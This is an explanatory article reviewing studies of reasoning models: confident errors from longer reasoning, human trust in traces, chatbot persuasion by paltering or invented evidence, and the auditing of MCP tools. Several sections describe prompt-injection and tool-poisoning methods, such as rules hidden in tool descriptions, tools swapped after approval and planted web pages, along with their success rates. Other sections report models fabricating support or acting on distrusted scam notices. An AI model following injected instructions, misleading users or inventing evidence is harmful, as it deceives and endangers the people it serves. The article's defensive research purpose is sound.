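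So o3 persuaded people in the harder version of the game, where it had failed against the program, apparently without the planning that version was meant to require. In the harder games against the program, it had asked fewer questions than human persuaders and revealed about twice as many facts. Moore and colleagues suggest that rhetoric and cooperative listeners made up for the missing strategy. But they ran o3 only at its default setting, so we can't tell from the game how much its reasoning contributed.

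None of these studies isolates the effect of reasoning effort on human readers. To do so, researchers would need to give people the same model with short and long reasoning, keep the length and speed of its messages equal, and measure both people's opinions and the accuracy of the model's claims. The test with 12 drafts comes closest, because it changed the amount of computation and measured what people believed afterwards. But it varied the number of drafts, so it doesn't show whether longer reasoning makes an argument more convincing to people.

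### Longer reasoning and confident errors

The effect on accuracy is easier to measure because no human audience is needed. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 reasoning models on three sets of factual questions, without access to the web or other tools. The researchers told most of the models to answer only when sure and otherwise to reply "I don't know", so a question could end in a right answer, a wrong answer or a refusal.

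For most models, longer reasoning did little to raise the share of right answers. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as much reasoning at its highest setting as at its lowest, with almost no change in accuracy. But the share of wrong answers often rose. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for the open model gpt-oss-20b.

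Most of the new errors, including 95% of those gpt-oss-20b made on SimpleQA, came on questions that the models had declined when they reasoned less. For example, a model might answer 40 of 100 questions after short reasoning and get 30 right, then answer 70 after longer reasoning and get 32 right. Its accuracy over all 100 questions rises only from 30% to 32%, but users receive 38 wrong answers instead of 10.

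The traces give some idea of how this happens. In one, gpt-oss-20b first suggested that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005", then invented supporting details and concluded "I am fairly sure it's 2005", which was wrong. In the model's incorrect SimpleQA answers, the final answer first appeared 46% of the way through the trace at low effort and 17% at high effort. The traces differ greatly in length, so the answer did not necessarily appear sooner in absolute terms, but most of a long trace came after the model had first named its wrong answer.

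Two of the 14 models made fewer errors when they reasoned for longer, mainly because they declined more questions. On SimpleQA, refusals accounted for 93% of the errors that xAI's Grok-3 mini avoided and 89% of those that a small model derived from DeepSeek R1 avoided.

Zhao, Hooi and Ng also offer a theoretical reason why accuracy stalls. Some facts, such as a little-known person's birthday, cannot be worked out from other facts. A model's reasoning trace depends only on the question, the model's fixed weights and chance, so a longer trace cannot contain more information about the birthday than the weights do. This limits accuracy on such questions, but not on mathematics problems, whose answers follow from the question, or for systems that can look the birthday up. The limit doesn't by itself explain the extra errors, which appear when a model becomes more willing to answer without knowing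 more. The researchers add that some reasoning can still help compared with none, and that only the gains from further reasoning level off.

*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split in newer models with a different kind of test. It asks models about small simulated worlds, such as a set of rooms with doors, fires and floods, where software tracks the true state of everything. Overall, Claude Opus 4.6 was wrong on 5.9% of these questions without reasoning and 6.4% with it. Reasoning cut its error rate from 3.7% to 1.7% on questions about things it could observe directly, but raised it from 20.1% to 25.2% on questions about cause and effect, such as what would happen after a particular action. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the same pattern.

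Current models still differ widely in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a large set of factual questions. Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, it calculates the share that the model answered wrongly instead of declining to answer. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November, reports rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives late-October rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Carbon guesses more than Argon, although it is newer and generally more capable, as Franzen (2026) also points out in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*.

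Knowing more facts does not stop a model from guessing. Only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more of the firm's questions correctly than GPT-6.2 Astra did. A model that gets 50 of 100 questions right and has a guessing rate of 59% answers about 30 of the other 50 wrong and declines about 20.

These figures compare models, not levels of effort. The OpenAI models and Claude Opus 5.5 ran at maximum effort, and Gemini 4 Carbon ran at high effort. To find out whether longer reasoning still adds errors, testers would have to run the same current model at several effort settings, as Zhao, Hooi and Ng did with 2025 models.

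### Whether a visible trace misleads readers

Users might take a long, orderly reasoning trace as proof that the answer is right. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited high-school graduates, who knew enough science to follow an explanation but could seldom solve the problem themselves. Each participant saw eight problems with an AI's answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly identified as right or wrong.

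The 25 people in one group saw only the answers. Four other groups of 25 also saw the full trace from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, a summary of that trace, an argument for the answer that another model wrote afterwards, or arguments both for and against it. The figures below are percentages from Palod and colleagues:

| What participants saw | All answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
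|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 57.3 | 60.4 | 54.2 | 53.8 |
| Full trace | 64.5 | 75.0 | 54.0 | 60.4 |
| Summary of the trace | 58.5 | 66.0 | 51.0 | 56.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 66.0 | 74.0 | 58.0 | 58.3 |
| Arguments for and against | 57.3 | 67.7 | 46.9 | 60.4 |

Participants in Palod and colleagues' study judged more answers correctly when they saw the full trace. They accepted far more of the right answers, while their acceptance of wrong answers stayed at 54%. The share of accepted answers that were wrong, which the paper calls false trust, fell from 47.3% to 41.9%. Even on problems that participants said they could not solve, they judged 58.9% of answers correctly with the trace and 46.7% without it. These full-trace results do not support the paper's conclusion that traces are "persuasive but not informative", meaning that they lead people to accept answers whether or not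 those are correct.

All four explanations brought false trust below the level for the bare answer, to between 40.9% and 43.9%, although the paper says that only the arguments for and against did. Those arguments had the lowest value, and people who read them accepted fewer wrong answers than any other group. Someone who mainly wants to keep readers from accepting wrong answers has some reason to prefer them to a trace.

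But the groups are too small to support many firm conclusions. Each made about 100 judgements of right answers and 100 of wrong ones. By a rough calculation, the margin of error is 13 points for the 14.6-point rise in accepted right answers and 14 points for the 7.3-point fall in accepted wrong answers with two-sided arguments, so the fall could easily be due to chance. The true margins are probably wider, because each person made eight of the judgements. The results contradict the claim that traces carry no useful information, but they cannot establish that traces are safe.

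Participants' opinions of the traces support the worry better. They found the trace helpful for understanding the answer in 56.5% of cases. In those cases they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged only 55.8% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. Finding a trace helpful was therefore a poor guide to whether the answer was right. It is hard to tell whether the traces persuaded people, since they may have called a trace helpful because they already believed the answer.

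The exam problems may also make the traces look more useful to readers than they would be on other questions. A reader with some school physics can spot a wrong formula, but a reader with no medical training would find it much harder to judge a trace's explanation of why wine is safe with an antibiotic.

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied how well people notice flaws in reasoning. They planted errors in an AI's explanations of moral judgements about situations shown in pictures, then showed each of 800 people one explanation and asked whether its reasoning contained an error. People caught 69% of contradictions and 66% of invented details, but only 39% of omissions, where the explanation skipped a necessary step. People also reported an error in 15.5% of the explanations that had none. Confident wording cut the odds that people reported an error by about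 two fifths, without changing how much they agreed with the AI or trusted it.

The omissions are the most troubling result because Park and colleagues found that they were also the most common flaw in the unaltered reasoning of six models. For example, a trace might never mention the user's second medicine. Every sentence in the trace can be true, and a reader who does not know that the second medicine matters will not notice that it is missing.

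### Telling a model to stay accurate

Someone can also use true statements to mislead on purpose. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Each participant then discussed it with a chatbot instructed to argue for or against it. The first three of their four experiments used GPT-4o, which does not write a reasoning trace before it replies, so the danger they measured does not depend on test-time reasoning.

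The standard GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories about as well as it debunked them, raising belief by 11.9 points when it argued for a theory and lowering it by 12.9 when it argued against one. Costello and colleagues' explanation is that people respond to claims that look like facts, as they did in the political experiments, and cannot check them during a conversation.

The researchers then told the model to use only accurate, truthful information. Promoting the theory now raised belief by just 4.55 points, while debunking it still lowered belief by 10.98 points. Promotion's effect shrank partly because the model failed to argue for the theory in 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote it, often because it began to set out accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations.

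In the remaining conversations, the model did argue for the theory, and it kept 64% of its usual effect. It did so by stressing suggestive facts, leaving out context and combining true statements to imply something false, which researchers call paltering. Paltering is hard to police because a fact-checker who checks each claim separately will find little to correct.

In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues tested newer models and explicitly allowed them to invent evidence. When arguing for a theory, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, and 41% of its claims were false. Grok 4 raised belief by 20.9 points with 82% of its claims false, and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1 points with 89% false. The model with the smallest share of false claims was the most persuasive, which fits the view that falsehood is not what makes these systems persuasive, though three models are too few to establish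 a pattern.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2, by contrast, argued against the theory in most of the conversations where it was instructed to promote it. Only 3.6% of its claims were false, and belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points. The experiment does not show what in the model's training produced this.

Correcting the false claims straight after the conversation also reversed some of the harm. Participants who saw the correction typically ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. Promoting the theory affected people's beliefs much more than what they said they would post online, but debunking it made them far less willing to share posts in favour of it.

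The instruction to stay accurate takes almost no effort to add and needs no extra computation, but a chatbot operator who wants to mislead users can leave it out. A refusal like GPT-5.2's is harder to get around, since the model refused even when its instructions allowed it to lie.

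## How external tools can steer a reasoning system

In the conspiracy experiments, the people who wrote the chatbot's instructions decided whether it would mislead anyone. A system with tools can mislead its user even when its operator means well, because outsiders may have written the tools' descriptions and the results they return. Attackers can tamper with either, and a tool's results can also mislead the model when no attacker is involved.

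### When outside evidence should change an answer

Tools usually improve answers, but *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) studies cases where a model has the right answer and abandons it after using a tool. In one example, the tool worked correctly. A multiple-choice question asked for the number of ways to choose 82 items out of 85, and the correct option combined the number 98,770 with an equivalent formula. Without tools, the model gave that option a 99% probability. With tools, it ran a short program, which returned 98,770 and confirmed that the formula gives the same number. The model then switched to an option with the number alone, reasoning that a single value was more direct, and gave this wrong option a 99% probability.

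The researchers describe such cases with three quantities. The first is the model's belief, meaning the probability it gives the correct answer before using the tool. The second is the probability that the tool's result supports. The third is authority, written λ, a number from 0 to 1 for how far the model moves from its own belief towards the tool's. The movement takes place in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. If η is the model's log-odds before the tool, ν the tool's and ρ the model's afterwards, then

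ρ = η + λ(ν − η)

Suppose a search result supports the correct answer with a probability of 60%, and λ is 0.5. The model's probability for the correct answer rises to 38% if it started at 20%, but falls to 79% if it started at 90%, even though the search result favours that answer.

A tool's results vary, so the choice of λ, the authority given to the tool, depends on the average log-odds they supply. Zhao, Liu and colleagues measure error with a logistic loss, which penalises confident mistakes most. As λ rises from 0, the expected loss initially changes at the rate −(1 − p)(E[M] − η), where p is the model's starting probability, η is the model's own log-odds and E[M] is the tool's average log-odds. If E[M] is below η, this rate is positive, so even a little authority increases the loss. Because the loss is convex in λ, it then keeps rising, and the best λ is 0. If E[M] is above η, some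 authority reduces the loss.

This rule is hard to apply because it depends on the probability the model assigns to the *correct* answer, and a system that could identify that answer would not need the tool. A model that assigns 99% probability to a wrong answer has a very low η, so it should rely on the tool. The rule also fixes λ before the result arrives, but a system that could tell good pages from bad ones would do better by relying only on the good ones.

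There is some evidence for this account of what goes wrong. The researchers tested three models on four sets of multiple-choice questions, with Python and Wikipedia as tools. For their main model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, they estimated whether the model's own support for the correct answer exceeded the tool's. Where it did, 15.2% of the changes turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with 0.5% elsewhere.

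Much of that contrast is automatic, because only a right answer can become wrong and a high probability has further to fall. The researchers allowed for this by shuffling the observed changes among the questions. Above the threshold, the correct answer's probability fell from over half to under half in 15.3% of cases, compared with 6.1% after shuffling and 10.2% in a stricter version that matched questions by dataset and difficulty. By the stricter comparison, the threshold accounts for about a third of these falls.

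### The same clue with more or less authority

An outsider may be able to change how much authority a model gives a piece of text, though not what the model has already learned. To test this, Zhao, Liu and colleagues started with cases where a tool had led a model away from a confident, correct answer. They took one misleading clue from each case and put it back into the prompt word for word, framed in different ways, without running any tool.

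Averaged over the three models, 49.8% of answers flipped when the clue appeared as tool output, compared with 44.1% when it appeared as ordinary context and 69.2% when it was framed as reflection. Adding a note to the tool output that limited its authority lowered the average to 19.1%, with a range from 0% for Qwen3.5-9B to 37.4% for Qwen3-Coder-30B.

Since the clue stayed the same, its presentation must have made the difference. But the label "tool" did little more harm than plain context, so the test is better evidence that presentation matters than that models defer to tools in particular. Ordinary rates would also be much lower than these percentages, because the researchers picked cases where a tool had already done damage.

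The researchers also reviewed 240 tool-assisted runs that ended in a wrong answer. In 34.6% of them, the model gave an answer despite evidence that contradicted it. In another 24.6%, the model treated irrelevant material as support, and in 15.0% it misread correct evidence, as with the 82 items. Low confidence was rarely a sign of these errors. In a larger automatic review, the model gave its wrong answer a probability of at least 80% in 98.2% of the cases where the evidence was contradictory or irrelevant.

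One possible remedy is to answer each question both with and without the tool, then favour whichever run ends in the more certain answer. The researchers' version, CASE, was right in 34% to 39% of the cases where the first two runs disagreed, compared with 21% to 29% for an existing method that also weighs answers by confidence. CASE was still wrong in most of these cases.

### Misleading background with thinking on and off

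Some models let developers switch their reasoning trace on or off, which makes it possible to test whether reasoning protects them from bad information. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking in a Crowd*, did this with two small models and 6,828 school science questions. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote short pieces of background for each question, some helpful, some irrelevant and some misleading. These are the percentages of questions the two models answered correctly:

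| Added background | Qwen3-8B, thinking off | Qwen3-8B, thinking on | Hunyuan-7B, thinking off | Hunyuan-7B, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4 | 96.2 | 70.1 | 83.1 |
| One helpful piece | 90.3 | 97.1 | 81.6 | 89.3 |
| One irrelevant piece | 85.5 | 94.7 | 73.3 | 82.5 |
| One misleading piece | 76.2 | 79.9 | 69.7 | 71.2 |
| Two misleading pieces | 74.9 | 77.0 | 63.6 | 62.5 |
| One helpful, one misleading | 85.8 | 93.0 | 74.4 | 83.3 |

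With no added background, thinking raised accuracy by 9.9 points for Qwen and 13.0 for Hunyuan. With two misleading pieces of background, it raised accuracy by only 2.2 points for Qwen and lowered it by 1.1 for Hunyuan.

Models gave more right answers with thinking on than off in 25 of the 26 combinations of model and background that the researchers tried. The paper concludes that thinking amplifies the damage from misinformation, which is true of the fall in accuracy. Two misleading pieces lowered Qwen's accuracy by 19.2 points with thinking on and 11.5 with it off. Leaving thinking on would still nearly always be the better setting for these models, but it helps much less when the sources are bad.

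Mixed sources did far less harm than uniformly bad ones. Qwen with thinking on scored 93.0% when given one helpful and one misleading source. So a search about wine and antibiotics may be much safer if it returns the official leaflet alongside a mistaken health page than if it returns only the mistaken page.

The test may also overstate how easily false information misleads the models. One piece of misleading text redefines "paradox" as a kind of exaggeration, just before a question about which figure of speech a sentence uses. A model that treated this definition as a rule of the exercise would answer incorrectly even if it could define the word correctly on its own.

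### Numbers that cannot be right

A source can mislead by looking rigorous. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models a simulated workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a figure, such as the share of customers a company keeps. The researchers varied how one source, an analyst, presented an estimate. In one version, the analyst described a sound method and a sample of 2,400 customers, but gave a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide. A correctly calculated interval from that sample would be about 3.5 points wide.

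When asked to review that claim by itself, every model identified the flaw at least 95% of the time. In the chat, they rarely identified it. Anthropic's three Claude 4.5 models questioned the interval in 15% to 29% of their reasoning traces, and in about half to three quarters of those cases they endorsed the analyst anyway. In one trace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted that "something seems off" and then gave the analyst's figure significant weight.

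On average across three subjects, adding impossible statistics to a sound method gave the analyst about 74% as much extra influence as adding valid ones. The effect varied by subject. In the marketing case, the flaw was a probability too small for the experiment's design to produce. The models seldom caught it even when they saw the claim alone, so missing knowledge probably explains some of the failure. In the customer case, where the models could spot the flaw, Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave the impossible interval about as much influence as no statistics, which Pradhan and Goley call the rational response.

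Thinking made little difference. Four of the models could run with it on or off, and Pradhan and Goley measured how far each model's estimate moved, from 0 for following the other sources to 1 for following the analyst. Averaged over the three subjects, the scores for impossible and valid statistics were within 0.03 of each other in both modes. (Their separate test of prompts has a larger gap for Sonnet, 0.64 against 0.72.)

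Giving the models a checklist of the relevant kinds of error had uneven effects. It reduced the analyst's influence on GPT-5.4 from 0.48 to 0.26 when the statistics were impossible, but only from 0.58 to 0.54 when they were valid. This result looks fairly selective, although the paper concludes that such prompts produce blanket scepticism. For the two open models, the checklist increased trust in both kinds of statistics. Writing the checklist also required knowing the likely errors in advance, and an operator normally would not know them.

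### Acting on a notice the model distrusts

A model may follow instructions from a source even after judging it unreliable. In *Beyond Belief*, five models first rated the credibility of 196 false notices from 1 to 7. Some notices requested passwords or payments, and others announced invented changes to schedules, places or procedures. A simulated user then asked the model to carry out what the notice required. Among the notices it had rated 3 or lower, Gemini-3.6-Flash completed the harmful action in 27% of cases, and Qwen3-14B did so in 99%. The other three models, all open, ranged from 63% to 73%.

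Much of this is obedience to the user. When the user only forwarded the notice and asked the model to handle it appropriately, the average rate of acting on distrusted notices fell from 67% to 27%. The model also couldn't check many of the false schedules with the information it had. Gemini refused every request for passwords or payments but acted on 48% of the false schedules and procedures, which it had rated 1.7 on average. The study did not distinguish between a model that acted silently and one that also warned the user, a difference that matters a lot in practice.

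Harmful actions could be more common in ordinary use than in these figures, because few real users will ask for a credibility rating before they ask for help. Without that rating, harmful actions rose by 15 percentage points on average.

A simple warning about misinformation reduced harmful actions in four of the five models. Gemini's rate fell from 29% to 7%, but its completion of legitimate requests also fell, from 89% to 48%. Training looked more promising for the small model Llama 3.1 8B. After the researchers trained it to refuse invented notices, its harmful actions on real scams and false claims fell from 77.5% to 27.3%, and it still completed 96.6% of legitimate requests. But without the rating question, harmful actions fell only from 92.2% to 70.9%, and the result varied greatly between training runs.

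### Pages planted for chatbots to find

All of these experiments put the false material directly into the prompt. In early 2026, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain showed that publishing it on a web page can be enough. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* describes how Germain published a page on a personal website ranking technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat. He ranked himself first, citing a win at a South Dakota contest that does not exist.

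Within 24 hours, Google's Gemini app and the AI Overviews above its search results were repeating the claim almost word for word. ChatGPT repeated it too, but Anthropic's Claude did not. The chatbots almost certainly found the page by searching, because a day is far too short for it to reach them through ordinary training. Gizmodo instead explains the trick as companies feeding unvetted pages into their models.

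Germain had chosen an easy target, since no other page covered the subject to contradict the lie. The experiment with mixed background suggests that a planted page would have less effect where good sources exist. But Germain also found commercial examples, where people might spend money or risk their health based on the answers. A maker of cannabis gummies had got AI answers to falsely describe its product as free from side effects, and answers about hair transplant clinics in Turkey drew directly on press releases from the companies they recommended.

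When Gizmodo later repeated the hot-dog question, Google's answer no longer named a champion. ChatGPT, when pressed, attributed the claim to a single misleading source. These corrections followed international publicity that most planted pages will never get.

On 15 May 2026, Google added "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" to its written definition of spam. Ticong (2026), in *Google’s AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages*, presents this as part of a crackdown after the BBC's investigation, but Google calls it a clarification of rules it already enforced. PPC Land agrees in *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) that the update adds no new rules. The update's effect therefore depends on how well Google detects manipulative pages.

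### Instructions in a tool's description

A planted page works when the model accepts its claims as true. In a prompt injection, an attacker instead puts an instruction into text that the model will read, and the model follows it as if it came from the user or the operator. The instruction can be in a tool's result or, in tool poisoning, in the tool's description.

A poisoned tool description can affect the model even if the model never calls that tool. An application usually gives the model the descriptions of all its tools together, so a rule in one description can change how the model uses another tool. With the antibiotic question, for example, the description of a calendar tool might falsely state that every medical search must include a certain seller's name. The model would then run a biased search, even though no one had tampered with the search engine.

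Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPTox*, measured how often models follow such rules. They collected 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers, then wrote poisoned tools and added them to the lists the models saw. In each of 1,348 test cases, a user made an ordinary request and the researchers recorded which tool calls the model wrote. They counted an attack as successful only if the model used one of the legitimate tools to do the harm.

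On average, attacks succeeded in 36.5% of valid responses. The rate was 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini, 70.9% for DeepSeek-R1, 61.8% for GPT-4o-mini, 59.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 34.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Older or smaller models often had lower rates, such as 14.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The most successful attacks, at 46.7%, changed one detail of an action the user had requested, such as an email's recipient. Such a change is probably hard to detect because the user did request the action itself.

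Models almost never refused, and the highest refusal rate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, was below 3%. When attacks failed, it was usually because the model ignored the planted rule, but in 18.9% of failures the model tried to call the poisoned tool itself. Wang, Gao and colleagues count these as failures because the attack was no longer hidden, although a user would probably not consider them safe.

Attacks through tool descriptions need different wording from attacks through tool results. The researchers took instructions from an existing test of attacks through tool results and put them in tool descriptions, where they succeeded at most 0.1% of the time with Qwen3-8B. They probably failed because they named an action without saying when to take it. A test of only one route may therefore miss a vulnerability in the other.

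The servers were real, but the researchers wrote the poisoned descriptions themselves, so the study measures how vulnerable models are to such attacks, not how common the attacks are. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Tools that change after approval

A tool's owner, or an intruder, can change the tool after someone has approved it, and checks made at installation will miss the change.

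Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, tested this with WebMCP, a new protocol through which websites offer tools directly to AI agents. The list of tools can change while an agent is working. Many sites also load code from other companies, for instance to show advertisements, and the researchers assumed that an attacker controlled some of that code. In a test bed, agents did jobs such as sending a sales report or paying for a shopping cart. An attack succeeded if the agent called a malicious tool and data reached the attacker. The table gives percentages of runs:

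| What the attacker changed | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Original task still completed (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced a real tool during the session | 100 | 100 | 82 | 18 |
| Took a real tool's name before it loaded | 100 | 100 | 100 | 17 |
| Added a tool described as a required step | 78 | 38 | 62 | 81 |
| Hid the instruction in a very long description | 35 | 0 | 72 | 85 |
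| Combined replacement and description | 78 | 35 | 70 | 85 |

Replacing a tool worked almost every time, presumably because the replacement had the expected name and gave the model nothing suspicious to reason about. But the original task then failed in more than four out of five runs, which a user would probably notice. False descriptions worked less often, yet the agent usually also completed the original task, so the user would have little reason to suspect a problem.

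Timing mattered too. In a separate test, replacing a tool with a false one always worked if it was done before the agent started, and never worked once the agent had fetched its list of tools. Lee and colleagues say the swap must come before the first call to the tool, but two of the failed swaps did, so the exact limit is unclear. False descriptions had no such cut-off, but gradually became less effective as the task went on.

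A tool's provider can attach a hint saying that the tool only reads data and changes nothing. When a malicious tool had a neutral description and no such hint, none of the three models called it. Adding the hint led GPT-5.4 to call the tool in 60% of runs and the other two models to call it in every run.

These rates depend heavily on the set-up. A misleading description succeeded against Claude in 38% of runs in the main experiment and in 100% in the test of separate fields. The attacker also needs control of code on the website, which is already a serious breach. WebMCP gives such an attacker a way to reach information that the agent brings from elsewhere, which an ordinary script on the page could not see.

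### Whether stronger reasoning helps

The clearest evidence that reasoning can hurt comes from tool poisoning. Wang, Gao and colleagues ran four sizes of the Qwen3 model with reasoning on and off, and the percentage of successful attacks rose sharply each time:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0 | 41.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.1 | 27.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.7 | 58.5 |
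| Qwen3-235B | 17.2 | 50.6 |

The researchers argue that more capable models are more vulnerable because they follow instructions better, including malicious ones. This explanation fits the comparison of reasoning modes better than the comparison of sizes, since the 14B model was less vulnerable than the 8B and the largest was less vulnerable than the 32B. The success rates also cannot show whether reasoning makes a model more gullible or just more attentive to everything in a tool's description. A model that follows a false rule because it is more attentive may also be better at following a real one, such as a requirement to ask before making a payment.

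Reasoning models can also be swayed by text that only looks like reasoning. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models*, asked 17 models to choose between a better and a worse answer, and inserted phrases such as "let me think" just before the worse one. Standard models kept their original choice about 10 percentage points more often than reasoning models. On questions of human preference, where there is no fact to check, the accuracy of OpenAI's o1 fell from 79% to 65%. The models were acting as judges, so this weakness also matters for models used to score answers.

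In the same study, however, when the researchers added a made-up argument for the wrong answer, reasoning models resisted it better than standard ones on factual questions, though worse on questions of preference. The factual result agrees with the earlier tests in which one model tried to talk another out of a correct answer, and reasoning made the second model less likely to give in. On the science questions too, reasoning nearly always made the models more accurate, even with misleading background.

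Reasoning seems to help most when the model can test a claim against something it knows, and least when harmful text looks like part of the task, such as a rule in a tool description. It cannot help when an attacker has replaced a tool without leaving any visible sign. This is an inference from experiments with different models and tasks, and some of the comparisons are between separate models rather than two settings of the same model.

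Newer models vary in how well they resist hidden instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 ignored the instruction hidden in a very long description in all 40 runs, while Gemini 2.5 Flash followed it in 72%. But Lee and colleagues compared different models, not different reasoning settings, so Claude's resistance may come from its training and have little to do with how long it reasons.

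## What an audit of external tools can check and what it misses

A model cannot tell by reasoning alone that someone has replaced a tool with an identical-looking one, so people need to examine the tools themselves. An audit can find hidden instructions, security flaws and excessive permissions, but it is much less able to establish whether a tool's answers are true.

### Eight steps

Suppose auditors examine the tools of the chatbot that answered the question about wine and antibiotics. A full audit has eight steps, and each can reveal a different kind of failure.

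1. List every connected tool, with its name, description and inputs. This turns up forgotten tools, whose descriptions the model still reads. The auditors have to get the list from the servers, because the public MCP registry does not store tool definitions. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, found none in the registry's 72,606 version records.
2. Identify who runs each tool, and on whose computers. This can expose an impostor or a service that has changed hands. Of 8,900 servers with more than one version, 370 had moved to a different host while keeping their registry name. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but the registry cannot tell a migration from a takeover. Popularity is a poor substitute for this step, since a server's stars on GitHub had almost no correlation with the number of security findings.
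3. Read the descriptions and the code. This can find hidden instructions, programming flaws, and code that does something other than what the description promises. The model cannot make that comparison itself, because it chooses tools by name, description and input format without access to the code, as *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) points out.
4. Check what each tool is able to do. This finds excessive power, such as a leaflet search that can also delete files. In *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026), a code analyser detected risky abilities in both Python servers but in none of the seven JavaScript ones, because it could not properly parse that language. Running the servers in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, exposed all nine.
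5. Ask the tool questions with known answers. This finds tools that are broken, out of date or impersonating another tool.
6. Plant false claims and instructions in the tool's results. This shows whether the model acts on them. Error messages belong in this test too. Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, study newer designs in which the model writes one program that calls many tools. If the program fails, the model rewrites it using the error message, which an attacker may have written.
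7. Record the approved version, including the exact descriptions and a hash of the code (a short fingerprint that changes if the code does). A later comparison can then expose a swap. Users may get no other warning, since *MCP-38* (2026) reports that current MCP applications do not alert them when a tool's definition changes.
8. Repeat the audit after changes, to find faults that arrived with an update. Among the registry servers that changed at all, at least half first did so on the day they appeared.

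*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) finds that auditors with limited time leave gaps if they recheck only the tools that have changed most often. It recommends tying each approval to the exact text and also rechecking all the tools at intervals. The gaps remain even though a few servers make most of the changes. According to the summary of Bharti's study in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026), the most active 5% of servers produced 61% of the changes over 89 days, and only 8.6% of servers ever rewrote their descriptions. Kraishan's much higher figure of 36% covers only servers with several versions. As a share of the whole registry, it is 15% over eleven months.

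Steps 5 and 6 require a working tool, which auditors may not have. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) completed automatic runs for only 35 of 100 popular repositories. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that the share of remote servers that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in twelve weeks.

### What static scanners find

Auditors cannot read thousands of servers by hand, so they use static scanners, which examine descriptions and code without running them. The simplest kind searches for suspicious patterns. Kraishan ran one on 14,353 servers and checked 294 of its warnings by hand. Among the checked warnings, 93% of those about software that did not specify exact versions of its components were correct, compared with only 17% of those about command injection, in which the computer runs outside input as a command.

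The same scanner found no poisoned tool descriptions, so obvious tool poisoning seems very rare in the public registry, although a pattern search would miss well-disguised instructions.

Scanners that judge a tool by its description miss flaws in its code. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) tested a Cisco scanner, using GPT-5.4 to judge the descriptions, on 130 servers with known flaws and 130 clean ones. The scanner missed 95 of the flawed servers and flagged 32 of the clean ones. Tracing how data moves through the code works better. In *Unsafe by Flow* (2026), a new program that followed data from its source to a dangerous operation found 30 of 32 confirmed vulnerabilities, while four existing scanners each found between 1 and 11. The new program's developers also assembled the test set, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere.

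In *MCPGuard*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) survey static scanners and other defences, and argue that attacks on MCP increasingly exploit the meaning of ordinary language, which traditional code checks do not cover. The paper also introduces AI-Infra-Guard, a scanner from the Chinese company Tencent, but gives no detection rates.

*MCP-Guard* (Xing, Qi and colleagues, 2025), a separate system with almost the same name, does have measured rates. It combines a pattern search with a trained classifier and a language model. The pattern search alone caught 38.9% of hostile texts in 1.8 milliseconds, and 97.7% of its warnings were correct. All three stages together caught 98% in an average of 456 milliseconds, but only 82% of their warnings were correct.

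That second figure would be much worse in practice, where attacks would be rarer than the 41% in the test material. The reported accuracy implies that the full system flags about one harmless text in six. If one tool in 1,000 were poisoned, auditors would have to review about 165 false alarms for each poisoned tool they found.

### Tools that are dangerous together

Two tools that each pass inspection can still be dangerous together. For example, a server might have one tool that writes files and another that runs commands but rejects any that contain a forbidden word. An attacker can use the first tool to save a script containing that word, then use the second to run the script, because the second tool checks only the command it receives and not the contents of the file.

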